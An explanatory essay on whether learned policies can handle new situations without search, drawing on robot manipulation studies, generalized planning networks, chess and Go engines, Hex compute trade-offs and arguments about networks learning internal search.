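Whether interpolation works depends heavily on what varied in training. A policy can interpolate to new values of a feature that took many values in training, as with new levels from a familiar generator or a bottle moved slightly. If a feature stayed fixed, the training data contains no evidence about whether the action should change with it. For example, when the bottle is always in the same place, "reach for the bottle" and "reach for this place" produce identical movements. Instructions can be redundant in the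 same way. When Fei and colleagues deleted them, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, presumably because the scene alone identified the task.

Entirely new tasks are harder still. In *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026), a robot model succeeded 3.6% of the time on new tasks without demonstrations, 18.2% with five and 54.2% with fifty. In a separate experiment without demonstrations, a single attempt succeeded from 0.35% of starting states, and at least one of fifty attempts succeeded from 5.9%. Choosing among a policy's proposals helps only if one of them is good, so even a search that always picked the best of fifty would have failed from about 94% of starting states.

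A state can also combine familiar values of every feature in a new way. Twenty features with ten values each give $10^{20}$ combinations but only 200 individual values. A policy that learned the effect of each feature separately could manage with a number of training cases closer to 200, but it would be relying on compositional generalization rather than similarity to a training case. The robot results are discouraging about such generalization. When Fei and colleagues applied two kinds of change at once, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than it would have if the effects of the changes were independent.

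## Can a policy handle new sequences by recombining parts it has learned?

A long task usually consists of shorter ones. Suppose the courier has learned ten delivery rounds, each of which passes five junctions and ends back at the depot, so she can drive them in any order and repeat them. There are then $10^6$ possible days of six rounds. In general, $m$ parts in sequences of length $k$ give $m^k$ combinations. Each part is a policy for a subtask, such as driving a round or picking up a cup. Robotics researchers often call it a *skill*.

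Six rounds pass thirty junctions, so each of these days is one of the 206 trillion turn sequences in premise 1. By combining her ten rounds, she can produce only about one in 206 million of those sequences, which is enough if the sequences she needs are among the ones she can produce.

In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, the pull toward run-time search depends on the number of distinct policies needed, not the number of distinct tasks. Only the ten rounds need distinct policies, so $N = 10$ and search isn't worthwhile. If each of the million possible days counted as a separate instance, $N$ would be a million and search would be much the better choice.

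This calculation leaves out how the courier chooses the order of her rounds. Picking one of a million orders takes $6 \log_2 10$, or about 20 bits, compared with 47.5 bits for picking one turn sequence. A dispatcher can give her the order as a list. The state may make the next round obvious, for example if only one parcel is left, or she may have learned a rule for choosing it. If she has none of these, she must compare possible orders, which is search.

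### One policy for any number of objects

In many planning domains, a fairly simple rule can read the next part off the state. A *general policy* is a single policy that solves every problem in a domain, however many objects there are. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, give an example for clearing a block $x$. Let $n$ be the number of blocks above $x$. The policy has two rules:

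- If the hand is empty and $n$ is above zero, pick up a block in a way that lowers $n$.
- If the hand is holding a block, put it down without changing $n$.

The same policy can also be written as a number that the agent tries to lower, $V = 2n + H$, where $H$ is 1 while the hand is holding a block and 0 otherwise. With three blocks on $x$, $V$ is 6. Picking up the top block lowers $V$ to 5, and putting that block on the table lowers it to 4. Putting the block back on the tower instead would raise $V$ to 6. An agent that lowers $V$ with every action clears a tower of any height, using two actions per block.

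Ståhlberg and colleagues trained *graph neural networks* to learn such functions without anyone choosing the features. Their network keeps a list of 64 numbers for each object. In each of 30 layers, it updates each object's list using the lists of objects that appear in the same fact, such as "A is on B". The network then combines all the lists into one value for the state. It can handle any number of blocks because it processes every "on" fact in the same way.

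During training, the value had to drop by at least one from each state to the best state that a single action could reach. In the tests, which used larger problems, the agent always moved to the neighboring state with the lowest value. These are the results for five of the eight domains:

| Domain | Objects in training | Objects in tests | Solved | Solved without revisiting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
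| Stacking blocks | 4–7 | 9–17 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Controlling an elevator | 3–18 | 21–90 | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Visiting cells on a grid | 4–16 | 25–121 | 11 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Collecting rewards on a grid | 9–100 | 225–625 | 3 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Logistics | 5–18 | 15–37 | 0 of 28 | 17 of 28 |

For the last column, the researchers prevented the agent from returning to a state it had already visited.

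Seven blocks can be arranged in 37,633 ways, and seventeen in about 27 quadrillion. Training cannot have included any state with nine or more blocks, yet the policy solved every block problem, taking 39.5 actions on average. On the 13 problems where an optimal planner finished in time for a comparison, the policy's plans were only 4% longer than the shortest possible.

The agent compares the states one action ahead, which is the shallowest form of search. But anything it knows about later actions comes from training.

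The failures come from limits on what the network can compute. In Logistics, trucks and airplanes carry packages between cities. To know which city a package is in, the network may have to link the package to a truck, the truck to a place and the place to a city, and this type of network can't express such a chain. After the researchers added such facts to the state, the agent solved all 28 problems when it was banned from revisiting states, but only 4 without the ban. On the reward grid, the agent has to know which way the nearest reward lies, but a network with 30 layers can't measure distances of more than 30 steps.

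Ståhlberg and colleagues also trained networks to give the exact length of the shortest plan, and the number of block problems solved fell from 20 to 0. This drop is expected, because shortest plans are difficult to find in the blocks world.

### Applying the same part more times

*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) explains why some domains have small general policies and others probably don't. The analysis works backward from the goal. To clear block B, the agent has to find the block on top of it, A, then clear A, empty its hand and lift A off. Clearing A is the same kind of goal as clearing B, so the same rule applies.

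This works because the agent can reach the subgoals in a fixed order without undoing the earlier ones. The *width* of a problem is roughly the number of conditions the agent has to protect while it works on the next subgoal. The width is 1 for clearing a block, since A has to stay clear while the agent empties its hand, and 0 for Logistics. A backward search can solve a problem with width $k$ and $N$ possible facts in time that grows roughly as $N^{k+1}$.

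A policy doesn't need this search if a simple test of the state shows which rule to apply. It then only has to follow the subgoals down to the first one that is still unmet. If each goal splits into $b$ subgoals, a plan of $T$ actions needs about $\log_b T$ levels of subgoals. With two subgoals per goal, ten levels are enough for a plan of 1,024 actions. Some tasks split less evenly. To clear the bottom block of a tower of fifty, for example, the agent has to go through 49 nested goals.

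The network therefore needs more layers as the nesting gets deeper. Mao and colleagues tested this on a simple version of Logistics by training on fewer than ten cities and testing on as many as fifty:

| Network | 10 cities | 30 cities | 50 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 layers | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| 3 layers for 10 cities, 7 for 30, 11 for 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The network had learned a step that works on any map, but it could plan longer routes only by applying that step more times. A reactive policy has a fixed amount of computation, so it will eventually run out of layers as routes get longer. It is debatable whether the deeper network searches. Mao and colleagues describe it as working through the map step by step every time it acts, without listing whole routes and scoring them.

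They expect that no small policy exists in general for Sokoban, or for tasks with limited resources such as free space or room to carry things. In these tasks, the agent has to choose carefully among options that look equally good, because a choice for one subgoal can make another subgoal impossible.

### Joining pieces of recorded routes

Recordings of experts also contain reusable parts, but nothing marks where one part ends and the next begins. Suppose one courier's recorded route goes from the depot past the church to the hospital, and another's goes from the station past the church to the school. The data contains both halves of a route from the depot to the school. Joining such halves is called *stitching*. If 100 recordings pass the church, each with a different start and destination, their halves can be joined into 10,000 different trips, only 100 of which were recorded.

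Behavior cloning doesn't guarantee stitching, even if the policy receives the destination as an input. Each training example pairs a state with a destination that the same courier later reached, so no example pairs the depot with the school. The policy can copy the second courier once it reaches the church, but at the depot it has to rely on similar cases. (This problem didn't arise in the earlier example of two routes crossing at a church, because both couriers were going to the same address.) Learning values with Bellman's equation can solve this problem. The second recording gives the church a value for the goal "school", and the depot then gets a value because it leads to the church.

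Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a property that would let a policy trained only on nearby goals reach distant ones. They measure how far a goal $g$ is from a state $s$ with a *quasimetric* $d(s, g)$. This is a distance that can differ between the two directions, as it does with one-way streets, but for any third state $w$ it satisfies

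$$d(s, g) \le d(s, w) + d(w, g)$$

If the two sides are equal, $w$ is a *waypoint* on a shortest route. A policy is *planning-invariant* if it takes the same action whether it is given the goal or a waypoint that the planner picks. It has *horizon generalization* if acting optimally toward all goals within some distance implies acting optimally toward all goals.

They prove that the first property can produce the second. With distances in junctions, the argument goes like this:

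1. Suppose the policy always acts optimally when the goal is at most ten junctions away.
2. Now take a goal twenty junctions away. The halfway point of a shortest route is ten junctions away, so the policy acts optimally toward it.
3. By planning invariance, the policy takes the same action toward the goal itself. That action is therefore the first step of a shortest route.
4. The goal is now nineteen junctions away. The same reasoning applies to each further step until the goal is within ten junctions, where the policy is already optimal.
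5. So the policy is optimal up to twenty junctions. The same argument takes it from twenty to forty, and after five doublings it reaches 320.

Planning invariance isn't enough without the first line. A courier who turns left at every junction, whatever her destination, is planning invariant but won't reliably get there. The first line is also a strong assumption, because it requires the policy to be exactly right about nearby goals in *every* state. Myers and colleagues state that their analysis covers new pairs of states and goals, but not entirely new states.

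The saving can still be large. If about a hundred of the town's 10,000 addresses are close to any given junction, training on nearby goals covers 800,000 of the 80 million entries in the courier's table. But the theorem helps only with long distances, not with large numbers of independent facts, so on the grid with twenty keys the policy would still have to master short trips from all 105 million states.

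A policy that picks the action with the lowest learned distance to the goal can be planning-invariant if the distances satisfy the triangle inequality. Myers and colleagues report that existing methods that build this inequality into the network show horizon generalization in high-dimensional tasks.

### New orders on a real robot

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *HeLM*, tested recombination on a robot arm that presses buttons, wipes a window, searches drawers and moves a banana between plates. One network turns short commands, such as "press the red button", into movements. A second network, adapted from a vision-language model, watches for events such as a completed press, records them in a written memory and issues the next command. The researchers then changed the tasks without training the second network any further:

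| Task | What was new | Subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button a given number of times | More presses than in training | 100% |
| Press colored buttons in order | Longer sequences | 95% |
| Wipe three parts of a window | A different order | 67% |
| Find an object in one of four drawers | An unfamiliar object | 67% |
| Move a banana and press a button | A different order of steps | 61% |

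The average is 78%, compared with 85.7% on familiar versions of the tasks. Both figures measure the share of subtasks completed, in any order, rather than the share of whole tasks. If the robot is supposed to press red, green and blue but presses red, red and blue, it scores two thirds.

This is more encouraging than the LIBERO results, where many policies failed when someone moved an object or changed the task. One likely reason is that the robot's movement network receives a separate command for each part, so it never has to extract the parts from a long instruction. The system also needed its written memory on six simulated tasks that require the robot to keep track of its progress, succeeding 45.8% of the time with it and never without it.

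In most of these tasks, the instruction gives the order of the parts, so the robot only has to keep track of which part it is on. People also decided in advance which events the memory should record. So the experiment shows that learned parts can work in new orders, but not that the robot can find a suitable order itself.

### When one part affects another

The count of $m^k$ assumes that the parts are independent, but the way a robot carries out one part often affects whether it can carry out the next. For example, a robot can lift a jug by grasping it from above, but it can't then pour because its hand is covering the opening.

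If the best way to carry out a part depends on which part comes next, a policy with ten parts has 100 cases to learn. In the toy model, 1,000 bits of training then provide 10 bits per case, while search provides 20, so search is again the better choice. If the best way depends on the next two parts, there are 1,000 cases. If it depends on everything that follows in a six-part task, there are a million cases, one for each possible task, so recombination doesn't reduce the number the policy has to learn.

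An agent can often avoid this by finishing each part in a neutral state. The courier goes back to the depot after every round. Someone building towers can put unneeded blocks on the table, where they don't obstruct anything. The robot can set the jug down and take it by the handle. These solutions take extra actions, so they suit tasks where an adequate result is enough. They also work only if the agent can undo its actions, which a Sokoban player often can't do.

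*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Anyverse Dynamics, describes a similar problem, in which a robot recovers its grip on an object but at an angle that prevents it from putting the object down properly. The researchers tested their system on 100 simulated household tasks, with ten versions of each. Human demonstrations of these tasks last almost six minutes on average. They report that the system completed 88 tasks at least once but only 11 in all ten versions.

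The gap between 88 and 11 is less bad than it sounds, because a robot that succeeds 90% of the time will complete all ten versions of a task only 35% of the time, while one that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries. The overall success rate was 45.4%. In the official test on hidden versions, which required a much smaller reasoning model, it was about 32%.

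The scores for individual tasks are more informative. When storing food, the robot met 84% of the goal conditions on average but completed only one version out of ten. The parts of the task may have interfered with each other, but independent mistakes could have the same effect. A robot that independently meets each of ten conditions 84% of the time will meet all ten in about 17% of attempts. Since demonstrations of the same household tasks were available for training, the results are evidence about reliability in long tasks rather than about new combinations.

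### Searching over skills

If neither the instruction nor the state makes the order clear, the agent can search for it. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) built a planner that chooses sequences of learned policies instead of single actions. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot that walks through mazes and a simulated arm that moves cubes. The policies were trained on recorded data, and each takes a goal as input, so pursuing each subgoal counts as a separate skill.

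The planner uses a *jumpy world model*, a network that predicts where the robot will be after it has followed a given policy for a while. It doesn't simulate the individual steps in between. In these experiments, each jump covered roughly 50 to 100 steps. The planner works like this:

1. It generates 256 candidate sequences of subgoals in the mazes, or 1,024 for the cubes.
2. For each candidate, the model predicts a state the robot would reach while heading for the first subgoal, then a state it would reach from there while heading for the second, and so on.
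3. The planner scores the candidate by the reward in the predicted states.
4. The robot starts following the first policy in the best sequence, and the planner runs again as needed.

This is search in the full sense. Farebrother and colleagues compared the same policies with and without it. The table shows the success rates for ordinary behavior cloning and for a stronger, hierarchical form of it:

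| Task | Cloning alone | Cloning with planner | Hierarchical cloning alone | Hierarchical cloning with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 49% | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| Large maze | 18% | 73% | 78% | 92% |
| Giant maze | 0% | 3% | 42% | 79% |
| One cube | 90% | 99% | 80% | 97% |
| Two cubes | 15% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| Three cubes | 9% | 92% | 64% | 83% |
| Four cubes | 0% | 76% | 24% | 67% |

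The ordinary cloned policy moved one cube successfully 90% of the time but never completed a task with four. With the planner, it succeeded 76% of the time. It already had the skills it needed but couldn't combine them on its own. This is the best evidence so far for premise 3, at least for policies trained this way.

Search doesn't make up for weak parts, though. In the giant maze, adding the planner raised ordinary cloning only from 0% to 3%, while hierarchical cloning reached 79% with the same planner.

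The comparison is also a rough test of planning invariance, since a fully invariant policy would gain nothing from subgoals on a shortest route. Adding subgoals through hierarchical cloning gained nothing in the medium maze and one percentage point with two cubes, but it gained 37 points in the giant maze and 43 with four cubes. The policy without subgoals therefore doesn't have horizon generalization over those distances.

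Search also takes much less computation with skills, because a plan contains fewer choices. A computer that checks a million candidates per second can check all the orders of six delivery rounds within a second, but it would need six and a half years to check all the turn sequences for thirty junctions. On the long tasks, success rates were on average 201% higher when planning over skills than when planning over single actions.

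A trained policy could also choose the skills, which would remove the need for search at this level too. Farebrother and colleagues compared their planner with HIQL and SHARSA, two methods that train a high-level policy to select subgoals or skills. In the large maze, HIQL succeeded 91% of the time and the planner, using hierarchical cloning, 92%. With four cubes, HIQL never succeeded, SHARSA succeeded 9% of the time, and the planner 67%. Training can therefore replace this kind of search in some tasks, but these methods didn't replace it when the robot had to move several objects.

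## Can a large enough network replace search?

Perhaps a larger network, trained for longer, could have moved the four cubes without a planner. Board games are a clean test of this idea because the rules never change, the players can see the whole board, and nearly every position after the opening is new. Researchers can also measure a program's strength by having it play hundreds of games.

The claim that a large enough network can replace search could mean that the network can play well without search, that it can play as well as the best programs that search, or that it can learn to play well without any search during training. The third claim is separate because a network that plays without search can still have learned from the results of another program's search. The evidence is different for each claim.

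Players' strength is usually expressed as an *Elo rating*. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games, and one rated 400 points above wins about 91%. Ratings are comparable only within the same group of players.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the game in 2017. Its network receives the board and its recent history. It outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, training repeats a loop:

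1. In every position of a game against itself, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The network's probabilities guide the search toward promising moves, and its estimates show how good the resulting positions are.
2. The program counts how often the search tried each move and chooses its own move according to these counts.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities get closer to the counts and its estimates get closer to the final result.
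4. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

After 40 days of training, the researchers tested the program with and without search. With five seconds of search per move, it had a rating of 5,185. When the network played its most probable move without searching, the rating was 3,055. Given that gap, the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program.

But the network alone was only 89 points behind AlphaGo Fan, which had defeated the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan used search and ran on 176 graphics processors. So two years of progress in training had nearly made up for the lack of search.

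AlphaGo Zero had difficulty learning long forced sequences. In a *ladder*, one player chases a group of stones, sometimes across the whole board. People learn about ladders almost as soon as they learn Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

### A chess network that learned from Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without search. They collected 10 million games from the website Lichess. For every legal move in every position, the chess engine Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. Labeling all 15.3 billion moves this way would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

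A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, then learned to predict these labels. It has 270 million parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Given a position and a move, it outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chances. To play, the program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the move with the best prediction, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

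The network could not have played well by memorizing positions. Only 14.7% of the positions in the test games also occurred in training, and most of those came from openings. For a set of 10,000 puzzles, the overlap was 1.33%, yet the network found every move of the solution in 95.4% of the puzzles.

In blitz games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest several reasons for the difference. Humans and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on. Programs may also be better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes. Blitz also limits how much the human players can search, because they have only a few minutes for the whole game.

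The network had two other weaknesses:

- **Repetition.** A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network sees only the current position. It can't tell that a move would repeat an earlier one. This is a lack of memory, like the courier's problem with the closed bridge.
- **Indecision in won positions.** The labels give every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, whether it takes three moves or thirty. The network may therefore start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and never finish. It sometimes drew or even lost such games.

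The researchers added a rule for each problem. If the next move would cause a draw by repetition, the program treats its winning chance as 50%. If the top five moves all have predicted winning chances above 99%, and Stockfish agrees, Stockfish chooses among them. So the program that earned the 2895 rating used search on some moves, but only in positions it had practically won. Labels that gave faster checkmates a higher value might have made the second rule unnecessary.

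### The 2019 prediction

Hubinger and colleagues predicted in June 2019 that a deep Q-network good at chess would plausibly have to search internally. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained works like a Q-network when it plays, since it estimates the value of each move directly. Its success shows that a program can play strong chess without a hand-written search over future positions.

That doesn't refute the prediction, because the network may have learned to look ahead internally, and researchers have found some evidence that similar networks do. Its training also differed from what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. A Q-network normally learns from the results of its own actions, but this one learned from 24 years' worth of Stockfish's searches. In Millidge's terms, it is an amortised optimizer trained on the output of a direct one.

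### Stronger networks since 2024

The strongest search-free play in recent work comes from networks for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero for chess and other games. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a network on games in which Leela had searched 600 positions per move. They compared it with older networks in a tournament, using the network from Ruoss and colleagues to fix the scale:

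| Network | Parameters | Evaluations per move | Operations per move | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues | 270 million | One per legal move | 427 billion | 2299 |
| Older Leela network | 195 million | One | 12.5 billion | 2096 |
| Chessformer | 191 million | One | 7.6 billion | 2374 |
| Chessformer | 191 million | One per legal move | 152 billion | 2466 |

The program in the last row evaluates the position after each legal move, which is a very shallow search, so 2374 is the fairest figure for a reactive policy.

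Size alone doesn't explain these results. The Chessformer is slightly smaller than the older Leela network but 278 points stronger. It treats each square of the board as a separate input and adjusts how strongly squares influence each other to suit the position. For example, it can link a rook to the squares that a rook can reach. In experiments by Ruoss and colleagues, enlarging the same kind of network from 9 to 136 million parameters gained 234 points, but then doubling its size gained only 40 more.

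It is less clear how these networks compare with people. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) reject the label "grandmaster" because online blitz ratings run well above tournament ratings and nobody has tested the networks at slow time controls. The only reported games against a person outside online blitz are in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), where the Chessformer won 5–0 against a player rated above 2100, a strong club player but far from a grandmaster. Networks can therefore play chess well without search, though how well is still uncertain.

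### What search still adds

A network usually plays much better with search than without it. Ruoss and colleagues tested AlphaZero and an earlier Leela network in three ways:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value of each next position | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela's policy network would score about 4% against the version of Leela that searches. The network trained by Ruoss and colleagues was 412 Elo points behind the version of Stockfish that labeled its training data, so it would score about 9% against that version.

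Better networks won't necessarily close this gap, because they also improve search. When Monroe and colleagues put the Chessformer into the full Leela engine, the engine gained more than 100 points at each of three time controls. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks then won three computer tournaments in which Stockfish also played. The best chess programs still search, and so far no network has matched them without searching.

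Checkmate puzzles show more precisely where a network without search falls short. A "mate in five" is a position where the player can force checkmate in five moves against any defense. Miłosz and colleagues tested the Chessformer on such puzzles and counted one as solved only if every move kept the checkmate within reach:

| Moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
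|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The last column divides each result by the one above it to estimate how often the network finds the right first move. This assumes that a mate in five becomes an ordinary mate in four after that move, which is only roughly true. If the approximation is close, the network's fall from 99.9% to 58% has two causes. Longer mates give it more chances to make a mistake, and a single decision gets harder when its result is further away, even though the network sees the whole board in every case.

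Still, 58% is a lot for a program that looks at no continuations. A mate in five takes nine moves, counting both players, and with about thirty legal moves per position, there are about 20 trillion possible sequences of that length. The network also tends to come close when it fails, ranking the right move second in 71% of the puzzles it got wrong.

A distant outcome isn't always hard to recognize. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), an earlier report on the same design, includes a position where the network finds the only move that draws. The move sets up a *fortress*, a defensive formation that the opponent can never break. A program relying on search alone might have to look dozens of moves ahead to confirm the draw, but a network can learn to recognize the formation.

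### Trading training for run-time computation

If more training and more search both improve a network's play, then more of one can make up for less of the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and try to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 agents using AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and then varied how much they searched when playing.

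On the largest board, ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much computation at run time. At that rate, cutting run-time computation to a 64th of its original level would take about 34 times as much training. No further substitution is possible once the agent evaluates only one position per move, because it has no search left to remove. The extra training can be worthwhile because it is done once and reduces the computation needed for every move of every game.

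Jones had expected a much worse rate. Training, unlike search, has to cover every position, which is why the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues divides it among $N$ instances. A 9 by 9 board has 81 cells, each empty, black or white, so it has up to $3^{81}$ (about $4 \times 10^{38}$) arrangements. If each arrangement needed its own policy, ten times as much training would barely improve any of them. The rate Jones measured suggests instead that most of what an agent learns in one position is useful in many others.

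Extra training replaces less search as play approaches perfection. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended the Hex experiments. At low levels of play, ten times as much training could replace about forty times as much run-time computation. At high levels, replacing only thirteen times as much run-time computation took about forty times as much training. Larger networks alone didn't get close to perfect play, so agents needed more search.

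Jones measured the exchange rate only on the 9 by 9 board, so the experiments don't show whether it also gets worse on larger boards. But the training needed for perfect play grew sevenfold each time the board gained a row and a column. If that continued up to a 19 by 19 board, the size used for Go, perfect play would take about 280 million times as much training as on the 9 by 9 board.

More parameters can make a program weaker. Neumann and Gros (2024, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*) found that AlphaZero agents for checkers and Oware, a board game played with seeds, improved as their networks grew, up to a point, and then got worse. In these games, many different openings lead to the same few endings, so endings make up an unusually large part of the training data. The largest networks became better at judging endings and worse at judging the more important early positions. All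 of these agents used search when playing, but it did not prevent the decline.

### Learning without search

The chess and Go networks play without search, but they all learned from it. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to match the choices of its own tree search, and the Chessformer learned from Leela's. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained another search-free network using Stockfish 17. These results show that a network can store much of what search discovers, but not that it could have discovered the same things without search.

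Miłosz and colleagues came closer to testing this. They took the finished Chessformer and let it play against itself without any search, making moves more likely if they led to positions better than the network had expected. After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8. Some of that gain may be luck, since it was the highest of many versions. Search also still influenced the training, because the method kept the network from abandoning moves that the original, search-trained network considered promising. (Training on puzzles instead raised puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but cost the network 258 points in actual play, so puzzle scores are an unreliable guide to strength.)

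OpenAI Five is much better evidence that learning doesn't require search. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). It acted on every fourth frame, so a 45-minute game took about 20,000 actions. It had at least 8,000 actions to choose from each time, which makes more than $10^{78{,}000}$ possible sequences.

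OpenAI Five uses a network with memory and never simulates the game ahead, in training or in play. It learned almost entirely by playing current and earlier versions of itself. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, in two straight games. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

However, OpenAI estimated that the system played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota over ten months of training. OpenAI also made the task easier by limiting the game to 17 characters out of more than a hundred, scripting some decisions, such as which items to buy, and rewarding progress during the game as well as winning. Success in Dota depends heavily on fast, well-coordinated fighting, so the victory is weaker evidence about long-term planning than it might seem from the 20,000 actions in a game. No Dota program of similar strength uses search, so it isn't clear how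 much search would add.

Deeper networks may make this kind of learning more effective. Networks for reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers, but in 2025 Wang, Javali and colleagues tried up to 1,024 in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*. Their simulated robots had to reach goals without demonstrations or a hand-designed reward. Each robot learned from its own attempts which actions tend to lead to which states. Greater depth improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task. A humanoid robot with a shallow network threw itself toward the goal, while humanoids with deeper networks learned to walk upright and, in one maze, to vault over a wall.

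In another maze, the researchers trained only on starts and goals that were close together, then tested on more distant ones. Deeper networks did better on the distant goals, which is the horizon generalization that Myers and colleagues described. But when Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of a small chess network while keeping its parameter count fixed, its accuracy on puzzles stopped improving at about 16 layers.

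### Positions that normal play doesn't produce

The success of these networks in new positions is less impressive if the positions resemble those in training. Almost every middle-game position is new, but most contain familiar formations in which similar moves tend to work.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues found positions in Go where the familiar response is wrong, as they reported in 2022 in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an opponent whose only purpose was to defeat KataGo, a superhuman program that combines a network with tree search. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It doesn't play Go well in general, but it can exploit one serious blind spot:

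1. The opponent places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a large ring.
3. The opponent gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo's network judges the ring to be safe, so the program doesn't defend it until it is too late. The opponent captures the whole ring and wins.

Strong human players can see the danger, and they have used the same trick to beat KataGo without computer help. Such rings are rare in normal games, so learning about them would have done little to improve KataGo's results in training.

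This is a clear case of learned responses failing on something new, as premise 3 predicts. But KataGo was also searching. The opponent still won 82% of the games when KataGo examined a million positions per move, and 72% when it examined ten million, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Search helped only partly, because KataGo uses the same network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search spends little time on moves that would save it.

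Training on the attack didn't fully solve the problem either. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested several defenses, including training on the ring positions and replacing the network with a different type. New opponents trained against the improved programs could still beat them.

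## Does a network that copes with new situations search internally?

Chess networks such as the Chessformer play well without a hand-written search, but training may have built a search into their weights. If so, the argument's conclusion would still hold for them. The theorems about small, fast policies don't settle this, because they support any run-time computation that can grow with the difficulty of the case, not only search. The argument still needs a reason why training would produce search in particular, or evidence that it does.

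### Search as a short program

John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) gives such a reason in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan for it. A route planner that accepts any start and destination is a simple example. He calls such a process *retargetable* because changing its goal only requires changing its input.

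johnswentworth thinks good search rarely works by listing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, though many people picture it that way. He agrees that such a process would be too wasteful for training to favor. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store starts with the tightest constraint, perhaps a free hour in her calendar, and then picks a store near where she will be then, without ever comparing whole plans. Ignoring constraints can also produce useful heuristics. In a maze without walls, the shortest path is a straight line, so straight-line distance is a reasonable guide to which corridors of the real maze to try first. This method works in many domains, so a general search routine doesn't need separate heuristics for every task.

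He expects training to find such routines partly because they are compact. Suppose a policy works only if each of its essential parameters lies in a particular tenth of its range. One random setting in $10^{100}$ works for a policy with 100 essential parameters, compared with one in $10^{120}$ for a policy with 120, so the more compact policy fills $10^{20}$ times as much of the space that training explores. He also points out that search problems contain smaller search problems. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle includes a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and one retargetable routine can find both.

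In a comment on the post, Thane Ruthenis adds that agents often meet situations for which they can't have memorized even a nearly correct response. He argues that if failure is fatal, this directly pressures them to become general. This argument is close to premise 3 and has the same gap.

### Search on a fixed budget

Ivan Vendrov argued that gradient descent does not select for inner search. A programmer can write a few lines of search code and let them run for an hour, but a network like the Chessformer does the same number of operations for every input. Any operations it uses for search are not available for better heuristics.

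Leela's search examined 600 positions for each move in the training games. If the Chessformer divided its 7.6 billion operations among that many positions, it would have fewer than 13 million for each, so its judgments would have to be much cruder. The number of layers also limits how far ahead it could look, because each step of look-ahead depends on the result of the step before. Internal search is worthwhile only if comparing many crude judgments gives a better move than one good judgment.

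In a comment on the post, Vendrov conceded that the existence of general methods for producing heuristics is a strong argument for expecting something like A*, a standard path-finding algorithm that extends the most promising partial routes first. He thought the point about smaller problems inside larger ones mattered even more, but only for *recurrent* networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly. A chess transformer, by contrast, goes through its layers once per move.

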